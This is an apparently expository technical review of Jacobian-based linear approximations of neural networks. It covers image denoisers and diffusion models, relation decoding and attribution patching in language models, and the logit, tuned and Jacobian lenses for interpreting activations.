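Mohan and colleagues measured the size of this set of patterns by d, the sum of the squared singular values. For a 40 × 40 patch, d was well below the 1,600 dimensions and fell roughly in proportion to 1/s as the noise level s rose. The clean image remained almost entirely inside the set at every noise level they tested, so the squared error is mostly the noise that gets through, about s²d. Because d falls as s rises, doubling the noise roughly doubles the squared error. With a projection onto a fixed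 set of patterns, doubling the noise would quadruple it.

Removing the biases also changed how networks handled unfamiliar noise levels. The researchers compared four architectures with and without biases. A 20-layer network with biases, trained on noise levels from 0 to 10, did poorly at 90, while the version without biases performed about as well as the best denoisers of the time. In the networks with biases, the total contribution of the biases was small within the training range but grew very rapidly outside it, where they removed too little noise.

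The scaling identity partly explains why bias-free networks generalise to noise levels outside the training range. Dividing a photograph with a noise level of 90 by ten gives a faint photograph with a noise level of 9, which is inside that range. A bias-free network's output for the original must be ten times its output for the faint version. Mohan and colleagues caution that their results show that biases prevent generalisation, but do not fully explain why networks generalise so well without them. Removing biases did not help networks generalise to unfamiliar amounts of blur.

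More recent work extends the method to other designs. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) builds a compact modern network without biases. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) wraps an existing network so that rescaling the input, or adding the same brightness to every pixel, does the same to the output. The brightness property is f(x + c1) = f(x) + c1, where 1 is an image of ones. Differentiating with respect to c gives J(x)1 = 1, so every row of the Jacobian J(x) sums to one. When the transformer SwinIR was trained only at noise level 25 and tested at 5, its filters were diffuse and it smoothed too much, while the wrapped version's filters still lined up with edges.

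These filters describe one noisy image at a time, and Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local".

### One matrix per noise level

Li, Dai and Qu studied diffusion models trained on photographs of faces. At each of the ten noise levels, they fitted one matrix and one constant to the denoiser's outputs across inputs. They also computed the Jacobian at individual noisy images and compared its singular vectors with the principal components of the dataset.

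| Noise level | Typical difference per pixel between network and fit | Main patterns of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 | Below 0.05 | Principal components of the dataset |
| 0.1 to 20 | Larger, with clear nonlinearity | Principal components above about 10, then patterns that follow the particular image |
| 0.002 to 0.1 | Below 0.05 | No clear pattern |

One matrix approximates the denoiser well at both ends of the noise range. At low noise, the denoiser returns its input almost unchanged, so the matrix is close to the identity and contains very little information about images. The denoiser does this partly because its design adds a copy of the input to the output and gives that copy nearly all the weight when the noise is low. At high noise, the matrix does contain information about the dataset.

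Most of the recognisable content of an image forms in the middle range of noise levels, where each image needs its own Jacobian. The denoisers that Mohan and colleagues studied belong mainly to this range, since their noise levels of 10 to 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 correspond to about 0.08 to 0.8 on the scale used here. Their edge-following filters are therefore compatible with the good linear fits at high noise, because the two findings mainly concern different noise levels.

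Li, Dai and Qu also moved noisy images along the first singular vector of the Jacobian and let the model finish generating them. At a noise level of 23, this changed the main content of the final image. At a level of 2, it changed colours and other details but preserved the overall structure, and at 0.002 it had no visible effect.

Wang and Vastola compared three pretrained diffusion models with the covariance formula and found that it explained more than 99% of the network's score at noise levels above 1.08. The score is (D(x) − x)/s², the direction in which the probability of a noisy image rises fastest. The unexplained share is therefore the squared difference between the network's and the formula's denoised images, divided by |D(x) − x|². Because D(x) − x is mostly noise, this share can be small even where the denoiser is nonlinear, as it is in the middle range.

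This makes 99% easy to reach when the noise is high. At a noise level of 10, each pixel's noise has a variance of 100, while a clean pixel has a variance of about 0.25, so a denoiser that always returned the average image would leave only about 0.25% unexplained. At a level of 1.08, leaving 1% unexplained allows a difference of about 0.11 per pixel, more than twice the 0.05 in the table, so the two results do not conflict.

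Wang and Vastola provide stronger evidence by comparing whole generation paths. Starting from the same noise, the formula and the network produced nearly the same intermediate images down to a noise level of about 1.9 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and about 4.4 for faces and animals. Replacing the first 15% to 30% of the network's steps with the formula hardly affected image quality.

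Wang and Vastola also explain why a high-noise denoiser should be nearly linear. When the noise level s is large, the weights of the possible clean images differ only slightly, and the differences are almost linear in x. In the two-valued example, tanh(x/s²) is then close to x/s². The argument requires s to be much larger than the spread of the whole dataset, √(trace C), which is about 55 for 64 × 64 colour images with a pixel standard deviation of 0.5. In practice the approximation works at much lower noise, and they suggest that smoothness and the small number of strong patterns in the data help.

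At the highest noise levels, a small difference per pixel between the network and the formula can also be misleading, because the best output is close to the average image whatever the input. When Li, Dai and Qu divided the error by the size of the output, the gap at high noise grew. They attribute this gap to the small share of training that diffusion models spend at those levels. Denoisers that they trained separately at each level came much closer to the formula.

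### Data covariance or the network's own computation

The fitted matrices closely matched C(C + s²I)⁻¹. The outputs of the two differed by less than 0.05 per pixel at every noise level, even in the middle range, where the network's outputs were much further from both. Li, Dai and Qu conclude that diffusion models that generalise have a built-in tendency to learn the Gaussian structure of their data (its mean and covariance).

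The match between matrix and formula is weak evidence for this, because the global linear fit to an optimal denoiser is always the optimal linear solution. Li, Dai and Qu note that the match requires the denoiser's errors to be uncorrelated with the noisy image, and they give two extreme cases where this holds, a denoiser that recovers every clean image perfectly and one that is close to the linear formula. They omit the most natural case, the optimal denoiser E[t | x], which satisfies the condition at every noise level.

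The distance between the network and its fit is more informative. For an optimal denoiser,

error of best linear denoiser = error of denoiser + mean squared distance between the two

At s = 1 in the two-valued example, this is 0.500 = 0.450 + 0.050. A well-trained denoiser is therefore nearly linear at exactly those noise levels where the best linear method is nearly optimal. These levels depend on the images and the noise, so they will be similar for good networks of any design. Li, Dai and Qu got similar distances with two kinds of convolutional network and a transformer.

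Li, Dai and Qu trained the same architecture on between 68 and 70,000 faces. With 68 or 1,094 faces, the network memorised its training images and reproduced them, and both the fitted matrix and the formula approximated it much worse. The equation above predicts this for the training images, because a network that reproduces the right face has a far smaller error than any linear method.

The matrix fitted to a memorising network also differed substantially from the formula, which is more surprising. A network that has perfectly memorised its training set is the optimal denoiser for that set, so a matrix fitted to it on noisy copies of those images should equal the formula computed from the images' covariance. The mismatch must come from imperfect training, an imperfect fit or the use of other faces as inputs.

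Experiments that kept the data fixed give the best evidence that near-linearity reflects something about the network. With the same 1,094 faces, a much smaller network, or one that stopped training early, stayed closer to the formula at intermediate noise levels and generated new faces. Because the covariance was the same throughout, the change in distance must come from the network and its training. This fits a tendency to learn covariance first, but it would also happen if limited networks can't store the individual faces. Li, Dai and Qu leave the mechanism open.

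The Jacobian can show which parts of an image a diffusion model has memorised. *JaRS* (2026) finds that at intermediate noise, the rows of the denoiser's Jacobian preserve the mean on content that the model has not memorised. It uses row sums to locate memorised regions. If the model reproduced a region regardless of its input, the row sums there would be near zero. A matrix fitted to all images would average over such regions.

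*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025) adds evidence that the data's covariance explains much of what these models do. Denoisers rely mainly on nearby pixels, which earlier work had attributed to the convolutional architecture. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues found the same reliance in the best linear denoiser, which is not convolutional, and traced it to correlations between pixels in the data. On specialised datasets, the patterns of pixel dependence looked very different and resembled the principal components.

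Wang and colleagues studied why diffusion models trained on separate sets of images generate similar pictures from the same starting noise. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. The covariance formula alone, computed from either set, predicted much of the resemblance. Images closer to the formula's prediction were also more similar between models trained on different sets, but the correlation was only 0.24.

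They then deliberately split the data so that the two sets differed in mean or variance along one principal component, and the generated images became markedly less consistent. This is better evidence than a good fit because the experiment changes the supposed cause. But the split also changes which kinds of faces are in each set, so it does not completely isolate the effect of covariance. Wang and colleagues add that deep networks can use statistics beyond the covariance, and images from the linear formula fall short of the networks' own, especially on varied datasets such as CIFAR-10.

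### Differences that only the Jacobian shows

Good denoisers trained on the same dataset should have nearly the same global fit, so these fits can't explain why one generates better images than another. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compared three image generators of increasing quality, all trained on ImageNet photos. Their denoising errors were nearly the same, but the largest eigenvalues of their Jacobians, averaged over 100 images at each noise level, rose with generator quality, most clearly at high and medium noise.

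The researchers also tested whether changing the Jacobian affects the quality of generated images. They added a second term to the training objective, for denoising a slightly altered input. Altering the input in random directions penalises sensitivity to irrelevant changes, while altering it in the direction of the network's error strengthens the response to changes that matter. Each version improved the images, and using both improved them further.

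By the identity for optimal denoisers, a larger eigenvalue would mean greater uncertainty about the clean image. That interpretation is less reliable for trained networks. A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, but *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) finds that the Jacobians of trained denoisers can violate both conditions. In a test with a known data distribution, where the exact Jacobian could be calculated, the trained network's Jacobian was clearly asymmetric and had a negative eigenvalue. It is therefore safest to interpret the larger eigenvalues of better generators as stronger responses to small changes in the noisy image.

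## Predicting facts and large edits in language models

A linear approximation of a language model usually starts partway through the model instead of at its input. As a transformer processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values called activations. The most important are in the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP layers, which are small networks, transform the vector at each position separately. The model then turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

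Researchers find out what an activation does by editing it. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses two prompts that differ in one name. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the small model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". If Mary gives the bag instead, it predicts "John". To make an edit, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace one activation with its value from the other prompt, and let the computation continue. If the prediction switches, that activation carried the information about who gave the bag.

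The Jacobian at the original activation predicts the effect of a small edit. But swapping in a value from another prompt can be a large edit, and the Jacobian may predict its effect less accurately. The size of an edit matters here just as contrast does for images.

### One matrix per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single matrix could replace the part of a model that gets from a subject to a fact about it. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the residual stream vector at the last token of the name, after an early or middle layer, and let F(s) be the final vector, from which the model gets "trumpet". The local linear approximation around one musician sᵢ is F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ). Averaging it over eight musicians gives a matrix and a constant for the relation "plays the instrument":

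W = mean of Jᵢ  and  b = mean of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

W is the Jacobian averaged over a very narrow distribution of inputs. Each prompt began with the other seven musicians and their instruments to make the model more likely to answer with an instrument.

The researchers collected 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts and tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, which date from 2019 to 2023 and are now of historical interest. They measured faithfulness, which is how often the linear map predicts the same first token as the model itself. They tested it on new subjects for which the model's own answer was correct. These are some of the scores for GPT-J:

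| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative form | 57 | 98% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 59% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% |

Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. A given score is less impressive when a relation has fewer possible answers, because a random guess among six instruments is right four times as often as one among 24 capitals.

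GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of dozens of companies, so the failures are not due to missing knowledge. None of the linear methods the researchers tried got above 6% on this relation, whichever layer they started from. Most of the failed relations have names of people or companies as answers, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

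They also fitted a matrix to the same eight examples by regression, and it was less faithful than the averaged Jacobian. A vector in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, but eight examples differ from one another in at most seven independent directions, so the regression had no data on the other directions. Each Jacobian covers all 4,096, so the result doesn't mean that Jacobians are better than global linear fits in general.

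In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that would explain why linear maps can work. They prove that a small transformer can store facts by building each subject's vector out of blocks, one for each attribute, such as instrument or birthplace. The relation in the prompt determines which block the model extracts. For a fixed relation, extracting a block amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix.

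### The scaling factor

The scores above include a correction to W. Without it, average faithfulness on GPT-J was 43%. Multiplying W by 2.25, the same factor for every relation, raised it to 59%.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain why the factor, β, helps. They write the prediction as

mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

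The first part is the same for every subject. If the second part is too small, the map gives nearly everyone the same answer. Suppose that the eight musicians have an average score of 5 for "trumpet" and 3 for "guitar". For a new guitarist, the Jacobians predict a change of −0.6 for "trumpet" and +0.9 for "guitar". The totals are 4.4 and 3.9, so the map wrongly predicts "trumpet". With β = 2.25 they become 3.65 and 5.03, and it correctly predicts "guitar". (Hernandez and colleagues multiplied only W and left b unchanged, which shifts the predictions for all subjects by the same extra vector.)

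Hernandez and colleagues also measured the shortfall directly. They compared how far the output moves between two subjects with how far W predicts it will move in that direction. The actual movement was 2.5 times the predicted movement for sports and 4.2 times for capitals. Some of this gap may come from an error in the predicted direction. A predicted change of the right length that points 60 degrees away from the true change covers only half the distance in the true direction, giving a ratio of 2.

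They attribute the shortfall to normalisation, which removes changes in a vector's length. Flat regions around the individual subjects could have the same effect, as in the denoiser for a two-valued signal, whose averaged Jacobian at low noise was far below its global gain. Similarly, if a model predicts each musician's instrument with high confidence, its output may change little when a musician's representation changes slightly, but a lot when one musician is replaced with another.

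One can also use the map in reverse to find an edit. To change the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument from "trumpet" to "guitar", one takes the final vector for "guitar" minus the one for "trumpet", multiplies the difference by a pseudoinverse of W, and adds the result to s. On GPT-J, such edits worked 81% of the time on average, including 99% for capitals but only 28% for fathers. The pseudoinverse has to leave out small singular values. If W has singular values of 10 and 0.01, its full inverse has gains of 0.1 and 100, so the input direction that barely affects W's output would dominate the edit.

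Edits worked better when they weren't divided by β, which made them 2.25 times larger than the scaled map implies. An edit succeeds if the new answer gets the highest score, so its length doesn't have to be exact. This may be why edits succeeded more often than predictions for almost every relation.

### Relations in newer models

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 3 7B, a model from 2025, and found the same spread, with 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they scored, so these figures are slightly optimistic.

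They then tried to predict which relations a linear map would work for, without using the relations themselves. They averaged Jacobians over subjects of one type in the prompt "[subject] is known for", adapting a method that averages them over a general corpus. They used the result to rank possible next tokens for each subject, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to the factual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, and the association held in all seven models they tested. A linear map therefore seems to work best for facts that are already prominent in the subject's vector, and a country's capital is more prominent in this sense than a person's father.

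High faithfulness can also overstate what a matrix contains. OLMo's answer to where a person studied began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can match the first token without identifying the institution. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties that recur across relations instead of encoding each relation separately.

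*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the averaged Jacobian did nearly as well on word forms without the added constant, though only in the older models GPT-J and Llama 7B. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, by Valer, Gresele and colleagues, fits the linear map directly instead of using Jacobians. Rohweder and colleagues cite this work as showing that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the question. Hernandez and colleagues had found almost no effect of wording, but they compared only a few wordings of four relations.

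### Thousands of edits from one gradient

Testing every activation with a separate edit takes a lot of compute, because each edit requires its own run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one gradient calculation. The researcher picks a number M that measures the behaviour, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". One backward pass gives the gradient of M with respect to every activation. The estimated effect of an edit is then

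(new activation − old activation) · (gradient of M at the old activation)

Attribution patching is the local linear approximation of a function with a single output. Two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of each edit made on its own. Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than running the model separately for each edit, when editing each attention head at each position in GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to find circuits, the groups of components responsible for a task, and did better than existing methods.

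Nanda found that the estimates were good for small components, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for the whole residual stream vector at a position. One reason is normalisation. Suppose a layer divides a vector by its length and an edit replaces (3, 0) with (0, 3). The output changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the linear estimate from the derivative at (3, 0) is (1, 1). This estimate includes the new component but not the loss of the old one, because slightly changing the length of the original vector does not change the output. Adding a small component, such as (0, 0.3), causes almost no error.

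Nanda suggests holding the divisor fixed, as the detached Jacobian does. In this example that gives exactly (0, 1), because the old and new vectors have the same length. Kramár and colleagues think fixing the divisor would probably help with edits to the residual stream, but they left testing this to future work.

### A saturated attention weight

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with real edits in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their main concern was important components that the estimates miss, because researchers can quickly catch a false alarm with a real edit but are unlikely to check a component that looks unimportant. Many of the missed components were queries and keys. An attention head compares these vectors to score each position it could draw information from, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up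 to 1.

With two competing scores, the weight on the first position is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the first score minus the second. Its derivative is p(1 − p). If the head puts 99% of its weight on the first position, then d is 4.6 and the derivative is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The table shows edits that lower d.

| Change in d | New weight p | True change in p | Predicted change in p |
|---|---|---|---|
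| −0.1 | 0.989 | −0.0010 | −0.0010 |
| −1 | 0.973 | −0.017 | −0.010 |
| −4.6 | 0.50 | −0.49 | −0.046 |
| −9.2 | 0.01 | −0.98 | −0.091 |

The last edit completely reverses where the head attends, but the gradient predicts less than a tenth of the effect. The example also applies to heads with many positions, because the softmax reduces to the same S-shaped curve when only one key changes.

The error depends on the starting point. Going from p = 0.5 back to 0.99 is a change of +4.6 in d. The derivative at 0.5 is 0.25, so the prediction is +1.15, more than twice the true change of +0.49. A linear approximation of a saturating unit, taken at zero, overshoots for the same reason. A component can therefore look too important or not important enough depending on which of the two prompts the gradient is computed on.

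### Repairs and their cost

Kramár and colleagues fix this case by recomputing the softmax. They calculate exactly the attention weights that result from each new query or key, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of M with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. It greatly reduced the number of missed components, although they still linearise the rest of the model after the attention weights.

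A more general fix applies Integrated Gradients to the path from the old activation to the new one. The true effect of an edit equals the average gradient along that path times the change in activation. *EAP-GP* (2025) describes the usual approximation, a sum over k points. For any smooth function, this approaches the exact effect as k grows. For the edit that lowers d by 9.2, the gradients at five evenly spaced points are 0.024, 0.118, 0.25, 0.118 and 0.024. Their average is 0.107, which predicts a change of −0.98 and matches the true change.

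Researchers who look for circuits usually use a method that needs less computation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describe. They move the whole input from one prompt's embeddings to the other's in m steps and average the gradients along the way. This takes about m gradient calculations for all components together. But all the other activations change along this path, so the average no longer exactly equals the effect of editing one component.

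Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the slope changes. In the softmax example, this term improves the prediction from −0.09 to −0.50. They also split large edits into several steps and correct each step. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The name task is the one with John and Mary.

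| Model and task | One gradient | With second-order term | Same, in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The single-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours of GPU time per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. Zhang and Wang estimate that averaging ten gradients separately for each attention head would take about 25 days.

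The correction made the Pythia result worse because those edits were too large for it. The softmax example has the same problem. If an edit lowers d by 20, the second-order prediction is that the weight falls by 2.1, but a weight of 0.99 can fall by at most 0.99.

The small gains on facts are harder to explain. On Gemma 2 2B, the five-step correction left an error of 40.7%, and the average of ten gradients left 40.6%. Both methods should approach the true effect as they follow the path more closely, so their agreement on a wrong value suggests that much of the remaining error has another source. The edits the estimates describe may differ from those made in the real runs.

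Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used the fact that within one prompt, the errors in most components' estimates have the same sign. They made 256 real edits per layer, took the median error of a representative sample, and added it to the estimates for components they had not edited. On Gemma 2 9B, this made the average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The method also helped on Qwen3 32B.

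The linear predictions also make similar errors across prompts. Correcting for each component's typical error, learned from some prompts, reduced the error in its predicted average effect on new factual prompts by 75% to 79%. Like the factor β for relations, these corrections use the model's real behaviour to adjust the size of a linear prediction.

### When the direction is wrong too

Rescaling can't correct a prediction that points in the wrong direction. For the father relation in OLMo, Rohweder and colleagues tried six values of the scaling factor β, from 0.5 to 5, at six layers, and the best combination matched the model only 7.5% of the time. The averaged Jacobian evidently fails to separate the right name from hundreds of others, whatever its scale.

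When an edit has a single measured effect, the direction of the effect is its sign. Attribution patching uses the slope at the start of the path, while the true effect depends on the average slope along the path. The predicted sign is correct whenever these two slopes have the same sign, as they always do for the attention weight above, which only rises with d. The predicted sign can be wrong if the measured quantity changes direction along the path. For example, if M = x − x², the slope at x = 0 is 1, so attribution patching predicts that raising x from 0 to 2 changes M by +2, but the true change is −2.

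Cancellation can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose a component raises M by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of +1. If the linear approximation overstates the effect through later layers by 10%, the estimated total is +0.1, and the component looks unimportant. If it overstates that effect by 20%, the estimated total is −0.8.

Kramár and colleagues found such cancellation among neurons in the largest Pythia model. Their correction blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It requires one backward pass per layer and estimates the component's importance but not the sign of its effect. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so the correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

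Zhang and Wang use the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate as a warning signal. A ratio near 1 means the estimate could be far off or have the wrong sign. For the edit that reverses the attention weight, the ratio is 4.5. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it also flagged 40% of all components, mostly false alarms.

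Such repairs do not help when an effect requires two changes at once. For example, if M is the product of two activations that are both 0, the gradient of M with respect to each is 0, although changing both to 1 raises M by 1. Exact edits made one at a time also have no effect, so the researcher has to edit both activations together.

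## Reading language models: averaged Jacobians against fitted maps

A relation map covers one kind of fact. Researchers also build matrices, one per layer, that turn any activation from the middle of a language model into a ranked list of words. Some researchers compute these matrices from derivatives, and others fit them to the model's outputs. The two methods can give different words for the same activation.

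### Three lenses

A language model turns its final residual stream vector into next-token scores in two steps. It normalises the vector, then multiplies it by a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix, W_U. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. An activation h from an earlier layer has as many entries as the final vector, so it can go through the same steps. This is the logit lens:

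softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens skips all the remaining layers. The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) applies it to the 34-layer open model Gemma 3 4B after the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the top tokens include "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which becomes less true further from the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the lens fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

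The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix A and a constant b:

softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Researchers train A and b to make these probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The tuned lens is therefore a fitted map, but not quite a global linear fit, because the training compares probabilities instead of minimising the squared error between vectors.

The Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic, where Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces the remaining layers with an averaged Jacobian:

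J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]  and  softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Here h_t is the activation at position t in the chosen layer, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at position t′. The average covers 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, with every position t in each sequence and every position t′ from t onward. If J is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens.

In a sequence of 128 tokens, only 128 of the 8,256 such pairs of positions match a position with itself, so the average mostly reflects effects on later tokens.

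The Jacobian lens aims to capture causal effects. A small change to an activation spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors, and J gives the average shift. The lens's top words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Gurnee and colleagues average over unrelated texts to separate this general tendency from the use of a concept in one prompt. On the spider prompt, *J-Space* found "spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens showed "spider". Spiders were the top concept in layers 22 to 24, and "legs" and "claws" followed at layer 25.

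### Prompts with known intermediate concepts

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that neither appears in the prompt nor is the next token. The sets cover multi-step facts, associations, prompts in several languages, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. They applied each lens at one chosen position and checked how highly it ranked the concept in any layer.

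The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and associations, but large for the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both. It found almost nothing for associations and poetry. The next token in those sets is a full stop or a line break, so a map can predict it well without ranking a concept highly.

The researchers also tested whether the model's output depends on the directions that each lens finds. For the Jacobian lens, the direction for a token is that token's row of W_U J. On multi-step prompts, they removed an activation's component along the direction for the intermediate concept. This changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much with the Jacobian lens's directions as with those of the other two lenses.

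A large change could mean only that the direction carries a lot of other information. A swap is a more specific test, because the answer has to change to a particular new one. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" along the lens directions changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across three sizes of Claude model, such swaps worked substantially more often with directions from the Jacobian lens than with directions from the logit or tuned lens.

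The ranking reverses for next-token prediction. The tuned lens matched the model's final probabilities best at every depth. The Jacobian lens matched them worst, and through most of the network it did worse than the uncorrected logit lens.

A multi-step prompt that asks the model to identify a planet and give its colour shows how these results fit together. Layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth.

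| Lens | Top words as depth increases |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit lens | Meaningless fragments below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onward |

"Mars" does appear in the tuned lens's list in some layers, but it ranks below predictions of the output. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early layers contain information about what kind of token the answer will be, and that the tuned lens then gives the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" at layer 38 doesn't show that the model has already computed the answer, because red is a reasonable guess for many questions about colour. Prompts with unusual colours as answers would help distinguish the two possibilities.

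The Jacobian lens needs little data. It beat the other two lenses with only ten prompts, and more prompts brought modest improvements. As with the relation maps, a few examples can be enough because each Jacobian covers every direction. However, the lens takes a lot of computation to build, since each prompt requires one backward pass per entry of the output vector.

### The first third of the network

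None of the lenses gives meaningful words in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The tuned lens still predicts the next token better than the logit lens in these layers, but Gurnee and colleagues traced this advantage to the constant b. When they removed b, the two lenses gave almost the same probabilities, so the matrix A had almost no effect. The constant is the same for every activation, but it could improve predictions just by raising the scores of common tokens.

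The Jacobian lens fails in these early layers, possibly because they don't yet contain concepts that the model could express in words, or possibly because they contain such concepts in a form that an averaged Jacobian can't translate. Gurnee and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct.

Some evidence suggests that the lens causes at least part of the problem. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses for eight open models, includes a variant that holds normalisation factors and some gates wholly or partly fixed when computing derivatives, much as Golden does for the detached Jacobian. According to the collection's documentation, this variant gives cleaner words in early layers. The model's activations are the same in both versions, so any improvement must come from the lens.

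Yan and colleagues instead attribute the early failure to errors of linear approximation, which should be larger when more layers remain.

### The gap for non-Gaussian activations

Yan and colleagues (August 2026) treat the Jacobian lens as an approximation to the global linear fit. Stein's lemma implies that the averaged Jacobian equals the fitted matrix W if the activations are Gaussian. The paper also gives the exact difference between the two matrices for other smooth distributions.

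Let p be the density of the activations, with mean μ and covariance Σ. If p is Gaussian, the gradient of log p(h) is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Let r(h) be what remains when this expression is subtracted from the actual gradient. If the output f(h) depends only on h, then

W − E[J(h)] = E[f(h) r(h)ᵀ]

The cubic unit f(x) = x³ provides a check. For two-sided exponential inputs with mean zero and standard deviation s, r(x) = x/s² − √2 sign(x)/s, so the gap is

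E[x⁴]/s² − √2 E|x|³/s = 6s² − 3s² = 3s²

This is the difference between the global slope of 6s² and the average derivative of 3s² found earlier.

The remainder r(h) averages zero and is uncorrelated with h, so the linear part of f adds nothing to the gap. One can therefore replace f(h) in the formula with e(h), the residual of the global fit. The gap then requires both a nonlinear network and non-Gaussian activations, and its size is at most

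√E|e(h)|² × √E|r(h)|²

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is tighter than the bound that Yan and colleagues give, which uses the variation of the whole output. If a linear map fits the network almost perfectly, the gap has to be small unless the activations are extremely far from Gaussian.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the Gaussian argument because transformer activations have heavy tails, including a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

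Yan and colleagues measured the residual error of the best linear map and the non-Gaussian gap in each layer of Qwen3-8B. Both shrank as the source layer approached the output, and the researchers report that the measured overall error agreed with their theory. This decrease is weak support for the theory, because less computation remains to be approximated near the output, so almost any measure of error would fall.

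### The total error needs a weight

The formula that Yan and colleagues use for the overall error is also wrong in general. Let y be the output, A the averaged Jacobian and G = W − A the gap. Give A the best possible constant, so that it predicts E[y] + A(h − μ). Its error is

y − E[y] − A(h − μ) = e + G(h − μ)

where e is again the residual of the global fit. Squaring and averaging gives three terms. The cross term vanishes because e is uncorrelated with h, which leaves

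total error = E|e|² + trace(G Σ Gᵀ)

The last term weights the gap by the covariance of the activations. Equation 18 in their paper omits this weight and adds the sum of the squared entries of G. The two versions agree if every direction has a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others, but real activations are not like that. Suppose that G has one entry for a direction with a huge variance and another for a direction with a tiny one:

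| Variance of the activation | Entry of G | Error added without the weight | Error actually added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Without the weight, almost all the error seems to come from the direction that hardly matters.

The unweighted sum also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that one can rescale the activations in one layer without changing the function the network computes. If the activations become ten times larger, W and A each shrink by a factor of ten, and the sum of squared entries of G shrinks by a factor of 100. The weighted error and the words that the lens gives stay the same.

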